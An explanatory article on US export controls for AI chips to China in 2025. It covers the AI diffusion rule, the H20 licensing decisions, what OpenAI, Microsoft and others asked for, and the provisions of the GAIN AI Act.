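# Where OpenAI, Microsoft and other AI firms stood on chip sales to China in 2025

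## Chip export rules and the companies they affected, up to August 2025

The United States restricts which artificial intelligence (AI) chips American companies may sell to China. The Commerce Department introduced these restrictions in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation, and has changed them several times since. By 2025 they had divided the American technology industry. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, wanted to keep selling to Chinese customers. Companies that buy or rent those chips, including Microsoft and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), had their own interests. In autumn 2025 Microsoft supported and Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first claim on chips that would otherwise be sold to China.

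### Who designs, makes and buys AI chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, carried out over weeks or months. Running the finished model (inference) takes more of them each time somebody asks it a question. Ordinary processors are too slow for either job, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do thousands of calculations at once, and link tens of thousands of them in a single data centre. The computing power behind a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

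Nvidia's main American rival is Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Both companies rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their chips, and on a few other suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's 2025 output at four to five million AI chips, about twice that of 2024.

Most of the chips go to hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing. Those three and Meta, which builds mainly for its own use, planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, up from $230 billion the year before. These figures come from *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing.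 OpenAI grew using Microsoft's data centres and Anthropic using those of Amazon and Google, so a chip shortage at a cloud company soon affects the developer too.

### Licences, and how the government measures a chip

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product abroad. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. The decision depends heavily on whether officials apply a "presumption of denial", which makes refusal the default, or a "presumption of approval", which makes consent the default. BIS can change this standard and the list of controlled products without a vote in Congress, and it can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. Congress can override BIS by passing a law, often through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on US defence policy, to which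 members regularly attach unrelated bills. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its current powers, passed in this way.

The October 2022 controls barred China from buying AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its banned A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company got them under the limit by slowing the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The processors themselves lost very little performance for AI work. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used H800s to train its language model.

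The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, simplified the test for a controlled chip and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The new test uses two measures, total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly total processing performance divided by the chip's area.

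Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication is there because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and a seller could otherwise choose the format that flattered its case. The H20, which Nvidia announced for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

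148 × 16 = 2,368

At 8 bits the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, and 296 × 8 is again 2,368. *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, rounds this to 2,400 and gives 15,800 for the H200, a more powerful chip of the same generation. One threshold in the 2023 rule begins at exactly 2,400, so Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below it.

The measure leaves out memory, which matters for inference because a chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating. Nvidia gave the H20 a lot of fast memory. The Institute for Progress, drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the banned H100 at inference, though far behind it at training. Inference performance mattered more by 2025 than it had in 2022, because developers now use inference to generate training data, to run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to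 let "reasoning" models work longer on a problem. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, but only when the memory was sold separately, so H20s containing it could still be exported.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Chinese buyers legally received about one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

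### The AI diffusion rule

Chinese companies could also get access to advanced chips through third countries, by smuggling or renting them. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI diffusion rule), which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists the United States and 18 partners in the first tier, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. Buyers based in those countries could import chips freely, subject to paperwork. Licence applications for the third tier, which covered countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial.

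Nearly all other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, fell into the second tier. Each could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. One H100 scores a little over 15,800, so the cap was about 50,000 H100s, the figure that Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) also gives. BIS would refuse applications to exceed the cap. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled, and a single buyer could take about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. H20s did not count because they fell below the threshold. The rule also required a licence for exporting the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models.

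Large cloud companies could avoid the country caps. A company based in the first tier could apply for a standing approval to build data centres in the second tier, and chips shipped under that approval would not count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In return, the company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep half of its total in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore place the equivalent of 70,000 in one second-tier country, more than that country's entire ordinary cap.

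The Congressional Research Service expected the applicants to be Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) was blunter and included the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in its subtitle. The terms favoured companies that already owned a lot of computing power at home, since every limit was a share of the company's total. But they also restricted where those companies could expand, and Microsoft later objected to the second tier.

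The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect because the Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), criticized the rule for burdening companies and insulting dozens of countries that it "downgraded" to a second tier. BIS told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it later. The older controls on China stayed in force. Also on 13 May, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

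### The H20 decisions, April to August 2025

By early April the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress argued that the sale was probably already illegal, because a separate rule forbids exports for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". The regulations define this as a system capable of 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations a second) on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute estimated that about 2,700 H20s reach that speed, so the buyers would have had to split their order among almost 500 separate clusters to stay legal. That estimate uses the chip's speed in a reduced-precision format. At the H20's slower full 32-bit speed, the limit rises to about 4,500 chips, and the order would still be enough for nearly 300 supercomputers.

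The government came to the same worry. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, and it gave the risk of use in a supercomputer as the reason, according to Nvidia's securities filing that month. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections, the very qualities that total processing performance misses. AMD's equivalent, the MI308, came under the same restriction. (The Congressional Research Service's timeline puts the H20 decision in May, but Nvidia's own disclosures settle the date.)

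Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April and expected charges of $5.5 billion. In its quarterly results of 28 May, Nvidia (2025) recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and for supplies it had already promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of the quarter's $44.1 billion revenue, and could not ship a further $2.5 billion.

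In July the administration reversed itself and indicated that sales of the H20 and MI308 could resume. The licences followed in August. The Financial Times reported on 8 August that the government had licensed Nvidia's exports after Huang met President Trump, and on 10 August that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in return for the licences. The Congressional Research Service noted two possible legal obstacles but did not conclude whether either applied: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence.

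Chinese officials were cool toward the H20. Their internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip in July, just as it became available again. McGuire thinks this was a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That is plausible given how short of computing power Chinese companies were, though he has no direct evidence of the motive.

Semafor's *Debatable China chip curbs*, published on 11 August, collected the arguments on both sides. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued that if China couldn't buy American chips, it would develop its own and might pull ahead. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, replied that China still could not make chips like the H20 in large numbers, so selling them filled a gap. Production estimates for 2025 support Krishnamoorthi. In June the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI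 chips that year, compared with Nvidia's four to five million, and Nvidia's were better. Hassett was worried about later years, which these estimates don't cover.

### What each kind of firm had at stake

Chip sellers risk losing the Chinese market. China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire's figures, and the April decision showed how quickly Nvidia could lose what remained. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it had no obvious other buyer for the stock.

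The Institute for Progress argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so making H20s left less factory capacity for orders from American customers, including cloud companies. This holds only if H20s and the chips those customers order need the same scarce inputs. In a later study of H200 sales, the institute found that every leading American AI chip competes with the H200 for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. The argument is stronger for future production than for H20s already in warehouses, which large American cloud companies had little reason to want.

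Hyperscalers also build data centres abroad, where the controls protect them from Chinese competition. McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owns and runs, which he attributes mainly to a lack of chips. But hyperscalers can legally rent computing to Chinese customers, who cannot buy the best chips themselves. The diffusion rule would have limited that business, but it was withdrawn.

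Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell chips, but they compete with Chinese laboratories. The most prominent of these in early 2025 was DeepSeek, which said it had trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800 chips. Its chief executive had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

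## What OpenAI, Microsoft and others asked for, January to August 2025

### OpenAI's blueprint and "democratic AI"

OpenAI set out what it wanted from federal AI policy on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), rests on the idea of "democratic AI", or AI shaped by three principles. The first is a free market with fair competition. The second is freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, as long as they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for it when they don't. The third bars governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten other states. The definition doesn't mention elections or independent courts, so a government could satisfy it without being a democracy.

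The blueprint's export proposals covered AI models, not chip sales. OpenAI wanted rules that would let companies share their most capable models with American allies, and limits on sending those models to adversaries who might misuse or copy them. The company said the United States needed to produce more chips and energy. It also warned that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and would go to China-backed projects if American ones didn't attract it.

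### The March submission to the White House

The new administration then invited ideas for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on 13 March with a 15-page submission signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) repeated the three principles almost word for word and proposed an export policy based on them.

Lehane argued that the government should keep technology away from China and also get as much of the world as possible to build on American AI, which he called "winning diffusion". He borrowed two terms from sales planning. The "total addressable market" was every country except China and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build on democratic AI, and he said Washington should help as many of them as possible commit to doing so.

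The AI diffusion rule had not been withdrawn at that point, and companies were due to comply in May. OpenAI proposed keeping its three tiers but sorting countries differently. The Biden administration had put 18 partners in the first tier and nearly every other country in the second. Under Lehane's version, a country could join the first tier by committing to democratic AI principles, which the US government would set out, and by posing a relatively low risk of passing chips on to other countries. China and a small group of countries aligned with it would make up the third tier. The second would hold only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology leak to the third, and they would have a published route for moving up.

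Most countries in the old second tier would probably have moved up under this scheme, since few had a record of diverting chips. But a country that made no democratic commitments and had never diverted chips would not fit any of the categories.

Lehane also asked the government to end country caps on computing. The Biden rule capped the second tier but not the first, yet he put this request on his list of measures for the first tier and then extended the list to the second. Sales to the second tier would still face tighter controls. Buyers there could import advanced chips if they met the first tier's security requirements and added further safeguards against diversion, such as protective features built into the hardware.

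First-tier countries would have obligations too. Lehane suggested that their data centres might have to exclude Chinese equipment such as Huawei's Ascend chips, refuse work for the third tier's military and intelligence services, and stay controlled by companies based in the first tier. He wanted the US government to coordinate worldwide bans on Huawei chips and other AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Two months later the government took a milder step, warning companies about the risks of using Ascend chips.

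### Chips for inference, and the H20

OpenAI wanted strict export controls on China to continue, including those already in force on advanced chips. Lehane added that the government "could also expand established controls" to cover advanced chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement-learning training, as well as components used to make AI chips and data centres.

This is the closest that OpenAI's submission came to discussing the H20. In March 2025 Chinese companies could still buy that chip without a licence, and it was strong at inference, which means running a model. Inference also takes up much of the work in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many attempts at a problem, a grading system scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A chip that runs models well is therefore useful for this kind of training even if it is poor at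 the older kind.

The best chips for large-scale inference, such as the H100, were already banned from sale to China. An extension would therefore have had an effect only if it covered chips that the existing thresholds did not, and the main such chip on sale was the H20.

OpenAI's reason to care appears elsewhere in the submission, where Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means each equal improvement requires multiplying resources by the same factor, so if going from 1 unit to 10 yields one step, the next step takes 100. He added that OpenAI had shown how to get such gains from computing used to run a model, whereas earlier progress had come mainly from training. If so, a country short of training chips could make up some of the difference with inference chips.

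Still, Lehane never named the H20, and the only AI chips he did name were Huawei's. He proposed no new threshold, and he wrote that the controls "could" expand without asking for them to. The summary OpenAI (2025) published on its website the same day mentioned updates to the diffusion rule but not controls on inference chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not name the H20 in his Senate testimony in May either, although the government had restricted it by then. OpenAI had proposed a principle that would cover the chip but had not asked for a ban on it. The government required a licence for the H20 less than four weeks after the submission, but it gave a different reason, the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer.

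OpenAI does not sell chips, so a ban would not have reduced its sales and might have slowed its Chinese competitors. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek, whose R1 model had come out that winter, showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

### Priority for turbines, but not for chips

The Defense Production Act lets the federal government require suppliers to fill certain orders before others. Lehane proposed using this power for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear, so that data centres could get power sooner. He did not propose using it for chips, but he did ask for government funding to help get chips for AI models built specially for national security agencies.

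A few months later, the GAIN AI Act would offer American chip buyers priority over customers in China. OpenAI was willing to ask for priority, but had not asked for it on chips here. Lehane gave no reason, so the omission is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of the idea. OpenAI may have considered power equipment a worse bottleneck than chips.

### Microsoft's case against the caps

Microsoft's objections to the diffusion rule came mainly from its president and vice chair, Brad Smith. He appealed for changes in February and made the case at length on 8 May, when he, Altman and two other chief executives testified before senators. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's record of that hearing, also contains the witnesses' written answers to later questions. Trump had just confirmed that he would rescind the rule, and the formal withdrawal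 came five days after the hearing, so the witnesses were arguing about what should replace it.

Smith objected mainly to the caps on second-tier countries, among them Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. He said the caps gave 120 nations reason to doubt that they could count on American suppliers. He argued that a government planning its AI infrastructure would hesitate to depend on a company that might be unable to deliver, and might turn to China.

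Smith supported this with the history of telecommunications. American and European companies such as Lucent and Ericsson set the early standards for network equipment. Huawei then invested in its own products, the Chinese government subsidised their sale, and many countries came to rely on them for their networks before the US government grew alarmed. Smith thought AI would follow the same pattern and that the first supplier into a country would be hard to replace. He told the committee that China was already starting to offer developing countries subsidised chips and local data centres.

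The comparison is weaker for 2025 because Huawei could sell network equipment abroad in large volumes, while China made few AI chips and needed them at home. A country frustrated with Washington in 2025 would have struggled to get large numbers of Chinese chips instead. Smith's argument works better as a warning about later years, when China might be making more chips.

Microsoft also had money at stake, because a cap on a country's chips limited what the company could build there. It was spending more than $80 billion that financial year on data centres and the equipment inside them, more than half of it in the United States, and was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries.

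Smith told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that even the most advanced chips should be exportable to data centres that met set standards for physical security and cybersecurity and were run by a "trusted provider". The provider would have to guard against diversion, keep the Chinese military from using the computing, and block uses such as designing biological weapons. The diffusion rule already contained such security standards, and Smith wanted to keep them. They would have suited Microsoft, which had the staff and experience to meet them, better than a small cloud company or a new local one.

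In a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, Smith went further and rejected sorting countries into tiers. He also objected to certain limits on quantity "absent a universal license". He did not explain that phrase, but it probably refers to something like the diffusion rule's standing approval for large cloud companies. If so, getting such an approval would have resolved part of Microsoft's objection.

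### Where OpenAI and Microsoft differed

OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted to keep advanced chips from China, sell widely everywhere else and end country caps, and both accepted security requirements for data centres abroad. They differed most clearly over country tiers. In March OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and let more countries into the first, while Microsoft wanted to drop them and judge each data centre and its operator, wherever they were.

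By May the gap had narrowed because OpenAI had changed its position. When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked each witness what should replace the diffusion rule, Altman said he was glad to see it go. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had proposed keeping the rule's framework. Altman accepted that there would have to be some constraints but did not mention tiers. He distinguished instead between training and inference, saying OpenAI would train its models and build its largest data centres in the United States, and build centres for inference with partners abroad.

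OpenAI had written in March mostly as a user of computing, but it was becoming an exporter of it and now had a business reason to want generous rules for those partners. Altman told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation about OpenAI for Countries, a new programme to help governments build data centres. In exchange, the governments would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure that OpenAI had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank.

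The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, is a good test of what "democratic AI" would mean under such a programme. Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman in writing why the country was a trustworthy partner. Altman pointed to its long-standing plans for adopting AI and argued that American companies should take part in them. He wrote that "smart export controls" should accompany efforts to align nations around free expression and safeguards against surveillance, but he did not claim that the Emirates met that standard. Schatz also asked what the country might do to make OpenAI reconsider. Altman named no political act and answered that foreign governments would have to follow American security rules and OpenAI's usage policies. In this case, obeying American rules seems to have mattered more to OpenAI than the third of its principles.

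Lehane and Smith also differed, less obviously, over Chinese customers who rent computing. Lehane wanted to prohibit third-tier countries from accessing any democratic AI systems. Smith spoke of keeping the Chinese military out of data centres, and of stopping "the wrong users" in China from reaching chips "for the wrong reasons". That leaves room for ordinary Chinese businesses, to which American cloud companies could legally rent computing. Smith was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant to make this distinction, but it would suit a cloud company's interests.

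The two also treated Chinese models differently. Lehane proposed that first-tier data centres might have to ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Smith told the senators that Microsoft forbade its employees to use DeepSeek's app, because of concerns about data going to China and about propaganda. But DeepSeek had released the underlying model openly, so Microsoft had been able to examine it and remove harmful behaviour. Microsoft offers its customers models from many developers, so it has less to fear from a Chinese model than OpenAI, which depends on its own.

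### AMD, CoreWeave and Nvidia

The other two witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. Su agreed that national security required some restrictions and asked for simple rules that were easy to enforce. Like Smith, she told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that foreign customers who could not get American chips would adopt worse ones, which would improve with use. She also doubted how much the controls achieved, saying that China was catching up because a developer could "get a lot done" without the best chips. A month earlier, AMD had lost the right to sell its MI308 chip to China without a licence, but Su did not mention this in her prepared statement.

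CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 GPUs and had a contract worth nearly $12 billion to supply computing to OpenAI. Intrator wanted controls aimed at specific threats and coordinated with allies, and complained that companies had too little chance to help write the diffusion rule. He also stressed that American AI cloud companies needed a reliable supply of components. He did not suggest giving those companies priority over Chinese buyers, and no other witness raised the idea at the hearing.

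Cantwell proposed that a country such as Malaysia that wanted American chips would have to let American cloud companies operate there and show that none of the chips were going on to China. Intrator and Su both welcomed this.

Nvidia did not testify. Cruz summed up its position as wanting American chips everywhere, "even in China", and contrasted this with the view that at least the most advanced processors needed restrictions. When he asked the four witnesses, none sided with Nvidia. Three of them had little to lose by this, because their companies bought or rented chips. Su, whose company sold them, had more to lose, and she was the most insistent that the details would need careful balancing.

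### Altman's doubts in August

In August 2025, the month the government licensed the H20 for sale to China, Altman told the press he doubted that export controls alone would work, a view compatible with wanting to keep them. Most of this position was already present in March. Lehane had opened his export section by arguing that the government should do more than restrict what reached China, and most of his other proposals were about building faster at home. In May, Altman had told the senators that he preferred "winning diffusion" to stopping it.

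The August remarks fit less well with the suggestion that controls might expand to cover inference chips. Expanding them makes sense only if denying China those chips would slow it down noticeably. OpenAI's figures partly support both views. Lehane said the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's computing budget could provide the same service about a year later. The actual delay would be longer, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which the controls would keep from the Chinese company.

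## How the GAIN AI Act put US buyers first, and what cloud companies stood to gain

Unlike the controls that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed, the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) made each sale to China depend on whether American customers wanted the chips or were still waiting for similar ones. It did not set a limit on how good a chip China could buy. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted it on 2 September 2025 as SA 3714, an amendment to the NDAA. The text is in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). On 6 November, they and four other senators introduced a revised and more detailed version as a separate bill, S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

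### Which chips the bill covered

The November bill applied to chips designed or marketed for data centres. It covered those already on the government's list of controlled advanced chips, close equivalents, and any chip that met one of four numerical tests. Three of these used total processing performance: 4,800 or more, 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 fails all three of those tests. Its score is 2,368, which over an area of 814 square millimetres is a density of about 2.9. But the bill still covered the H20 because it meets the remaining test, on data speed. A chip can meet that test with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20 has about 4,000.

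The September amendment had the same bandwidth test. Either version would have written into law a licence requirement for the H20 that BIS had imposed by letter in April and could have lifted just as easily. The November bill would have let BIS add new technical measures after three years, but not remove the existing ones.

### From public notice to licence

Under the bill, a company selling covered chips to a Chinese customer would still have applied to BIS for an export licence, but it would also have had to certify several statements in its application. BIS would have had to refuse any application without them, and could still have refused a complete one.

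The seller had to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal. It had to publish a notice of the chips on offer and give American buyers at least 15 business days to request some or all of them. A buyer that made a request had another 15 business days to take "material steps" to complete the purchase. If it did, the seller had to favor that buyer over the Chinese customer. The two periods add up to about six weeks.

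For the backlog certification, the seller had to state that no American request for the same chip, or a comparable one, was overdue. It also had to state that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing such a backlog over the next 12 months or cutting critical production capacity for American buyers. Finally, it had to certify that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

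Suppose a chip designer agrees to sell 100,000 older chips to a Chinese company. It publishes the notice, and an American firm asks for 30,000 and pays a deposit in time. The seller must sell that firm the 30,000, which leaves 70,000 for China. But a second American firm has ordered 5,000 newer chips, made on the same packaging lines, and they are two months late. Because the seller has a backlog of a comparable product, it can't truthfully make the certification, and BIS must refuse a licence for all 70,000. The bill had no provision for reducing the Chinese order in proportion to the American shortfall, so the seller would have to deliver the 5,000 late chips and apply again.

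How often this happened would have depended on what counted as comparable and what counted as late. Under the November bill, chips were comparable if they used a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". Because of the "or", sharing one scarce input might be enough. For example, Nvidia's H20 and its newer Blackwell chips use different versions of TSMC's packaging, but both need advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory.

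The test for lateness was looser. An American order counted as backlog only if the seller could not fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. If every customer waits nine months for a new chip, nine months may be the standard, and an order in its eighth month would not count. Longer delays could therefore become acceptable as a general shortage worsened. BIS had 90 days to seek public comment and write guidance, and an administration that wanted to sell chips to China could have weakened the test considerably through that guidance.

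### What changed between September and November

The Senate passed its version of the NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Act's wording appears to have been close to that of the September amendment, SA 3714. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) summarised the section that passed, and the summary matches SA 3714 on every point it covers.

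*“America First” for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists a further certification in the Senate's text, that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home market. But that certification does not appear in SA 3714, the summary by Pagano and colleagues, or the November bill.

Two weeks after the vote, Banks told Bloomberg Government about a new round of changes to the bill and said "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways" (*Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). That is partly true of the bill he introduced in November. The September amendment applied its certification to shipments to certain countries. The November bill applied it to any buyer that was located in a country of concern or had its headquarters or ultimate parent company there, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would count. A House version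 dated 30 October, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used the same approach.

In other ways the November bill was milder. The September amendment required a licence to ship advanced chips to any country outside three groups that the export regulations already favoured. The November bill required one only for buyers tied to a country of concern, though existing licence rules for other destinations stayed in place. The sponsors also dropped a statement that US policy should be to deny licences for the most powerful chips, those scoring 4,800 or more.

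The definition of "country of concern" also changed. In September it meant a country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to a state under a comprehensive US arms embargo. (The certification covered the embargoed states separately.) This definition could have included some US partners. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2021 that US intelligence agencies suspected China of building a military facility at a port in the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft was expanding. The November bill instead used existing lists of embargoed and similarly restricted countries, which do not include the Emirates, and named Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts the total at about two dozen countries.

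The September amendment required sellers to publish the price and quantity of the Chinese deal and let American buyers claim chips on the same terms. The November bill also let sellers keep prices, contract terms, delivery schedules and customers' names confidential. American buyers would then have found it hard to tell whether a Chinese customer was getting a better price, and would have had to rely on BIS to check.

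### What hyperscalers stood to gain

Large American cloud companies had little use for the H20, so they stood to gain little from the right to buy it first. The backlog certification would have helped them more, because a company waiting for late Blackwell chips could have held up H20 sales to China without buying any H20s. That would have given Nvidia a strong reason to deliver the Blackwells.

This would also have given cloud companies bargaining power. Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s in a single quarter, and under the bill a much smaller overdue order could have blocked sales on that scale. A customer might have used this to press for earlier delivery or a better price. The bill told BIS to write rules for American buyers who invoked the right of first refusal in bad faith, but not for those who placed purchase orders to create a backlog, which left some room for abuse.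 But hyperscalers had reason to be careful, since they would still need Nvidia's goodwill for the next generation of chips.

The November bill added a benefit that had nothing to do with China. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to countries that were not of concern without certain export licences, provided the chips stayed under its ownership and control once in operation. BIS would decide which companies qualified, under rules that had to include these conditions:

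- The company had physical security, cybersecurity and other measures to stop anyone from diverting the chips, and complied with export rules.
- It kept at least half of its computing power from covered chips in the United States, measured by total processing performance.
- No entity based in a country of concern, or doing most of its business there, owned more than 10% of it, directly or indirectly.
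- It gave preference to chips and components from factories that supported the revival of American chipmaking.
- It underwent a yearly audit, or made a yearly attestation, on security, location and ownership.

Microsoft would probably have met the location and ownership tests. More than half of its data-centre spending was in the United States, and no Chinese shareholder held close to a tenth of the company.

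The GAIN AI Act would have let a trusted United States person with the equivalent of a million H100s put up to 500,000 of them in the Emirates, unless BIS added its own limits. The AI diffusion rule's 7% limit would have allowed only 70,000. The act's terms came close to the system Smith had asked senators for in May, with trusted providers and no country caps.

Microsoft's experience in the Emirates shows how licensing makes it harder for a cloud company to plan. In November 2025 Smith wrote that Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there under licences from the Biden administration. It needed new licences to add more, and the Commerce Department granted them in September 2025, eight months into Trump's term. They covered the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, supplied as Nvidia's much newer GB300s, and came with stricter safeguards. Microsoft planned to invest $15.2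 billion in the country between 2023 and the end of 2029, but it could not know how many chips it would be able to install, or when, until Washington decided.

If Microsoft had qualified as trusted, it might have skipped much of this, but the bill's wording left some doubt. The exemption lifted licence requirements under only two sections of the export regulations, 742.4 and 744.23. Advanced AI chips also fall under regional-stability controls in section 742.6, which the bill didn't mention. The sponsors presumably meant the exemption to work, but on a literal reading Microsoft might still have needed a licence to send chips to the Emirates.

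The exemption suited companies that own their data centres better than developers that rent. G42, a local company, was to build OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Emirates. If G42 owned the chips, OpenAI could not have used the exemption for them. The listed conditions also did not stop a trusted company from renting computing to Chinese customers, which Smith's remarks in May had not ruled out either.

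The November bill also excluded chips "designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use" from the certification. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips for their own data centres, so they would not have had to offer those chips to competitors before shipping them to a site in a country of concern. The gain was small, because they had few such shipments, and uncertain, because the bill did not define internal use. Google rents its chips to cloud customers, and BIS would have had to decide whether that counted as internal use.

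### Whether start-ups would have benefited

The sponsors rarely talked about cloud companies. ExecutiveGov reported that they wanted American businesses, start-ups and universities to get the chips they needed before any went abroad. Warren spoke of small firms waiting "in line behind China's tech giants". American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* describes unequal access to chips as one of the problems the bill was meant to fix.

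The bill gave small American buyers no priority over large ones. The November version expressly denied federal officials the power to choose between American buyers who wanted the same chips. That left the choice to the seller, which had a strong incentive to favour customers that spend billions of dollars a year. The September amendment would have helped small buyers slightly more, since it called for an online portal and a procedure for combining small requests until they matched the whole quantity on offer. The November bill dropped both, though it still let a buyer request part of a shipment.

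As written, the backlog certification helped small buyers more than large ones. It set no minimum order size, so a start-up's overdue order for 200 chips could block a sale to China just as Microsoft's could. Small orders are also the easiest to fill, so a seller eager to export might well have filled them first. But only start-ups that ordered directly from the chip designer would have benefited this way. Many buy through server makers or rent from cloud companies, and they would have benefited only if the extra supply lowered prices or shortened waits at those companies.

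### Whether sales to China left Americans short

All of this assumes that selling chips to China leaves fewer for Americans. The September amendment stated this as fact, saying that American buyers were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips while production for embargoed countries and their close partners took up capacity. The November bill left out these findings but kept the certification based on them.

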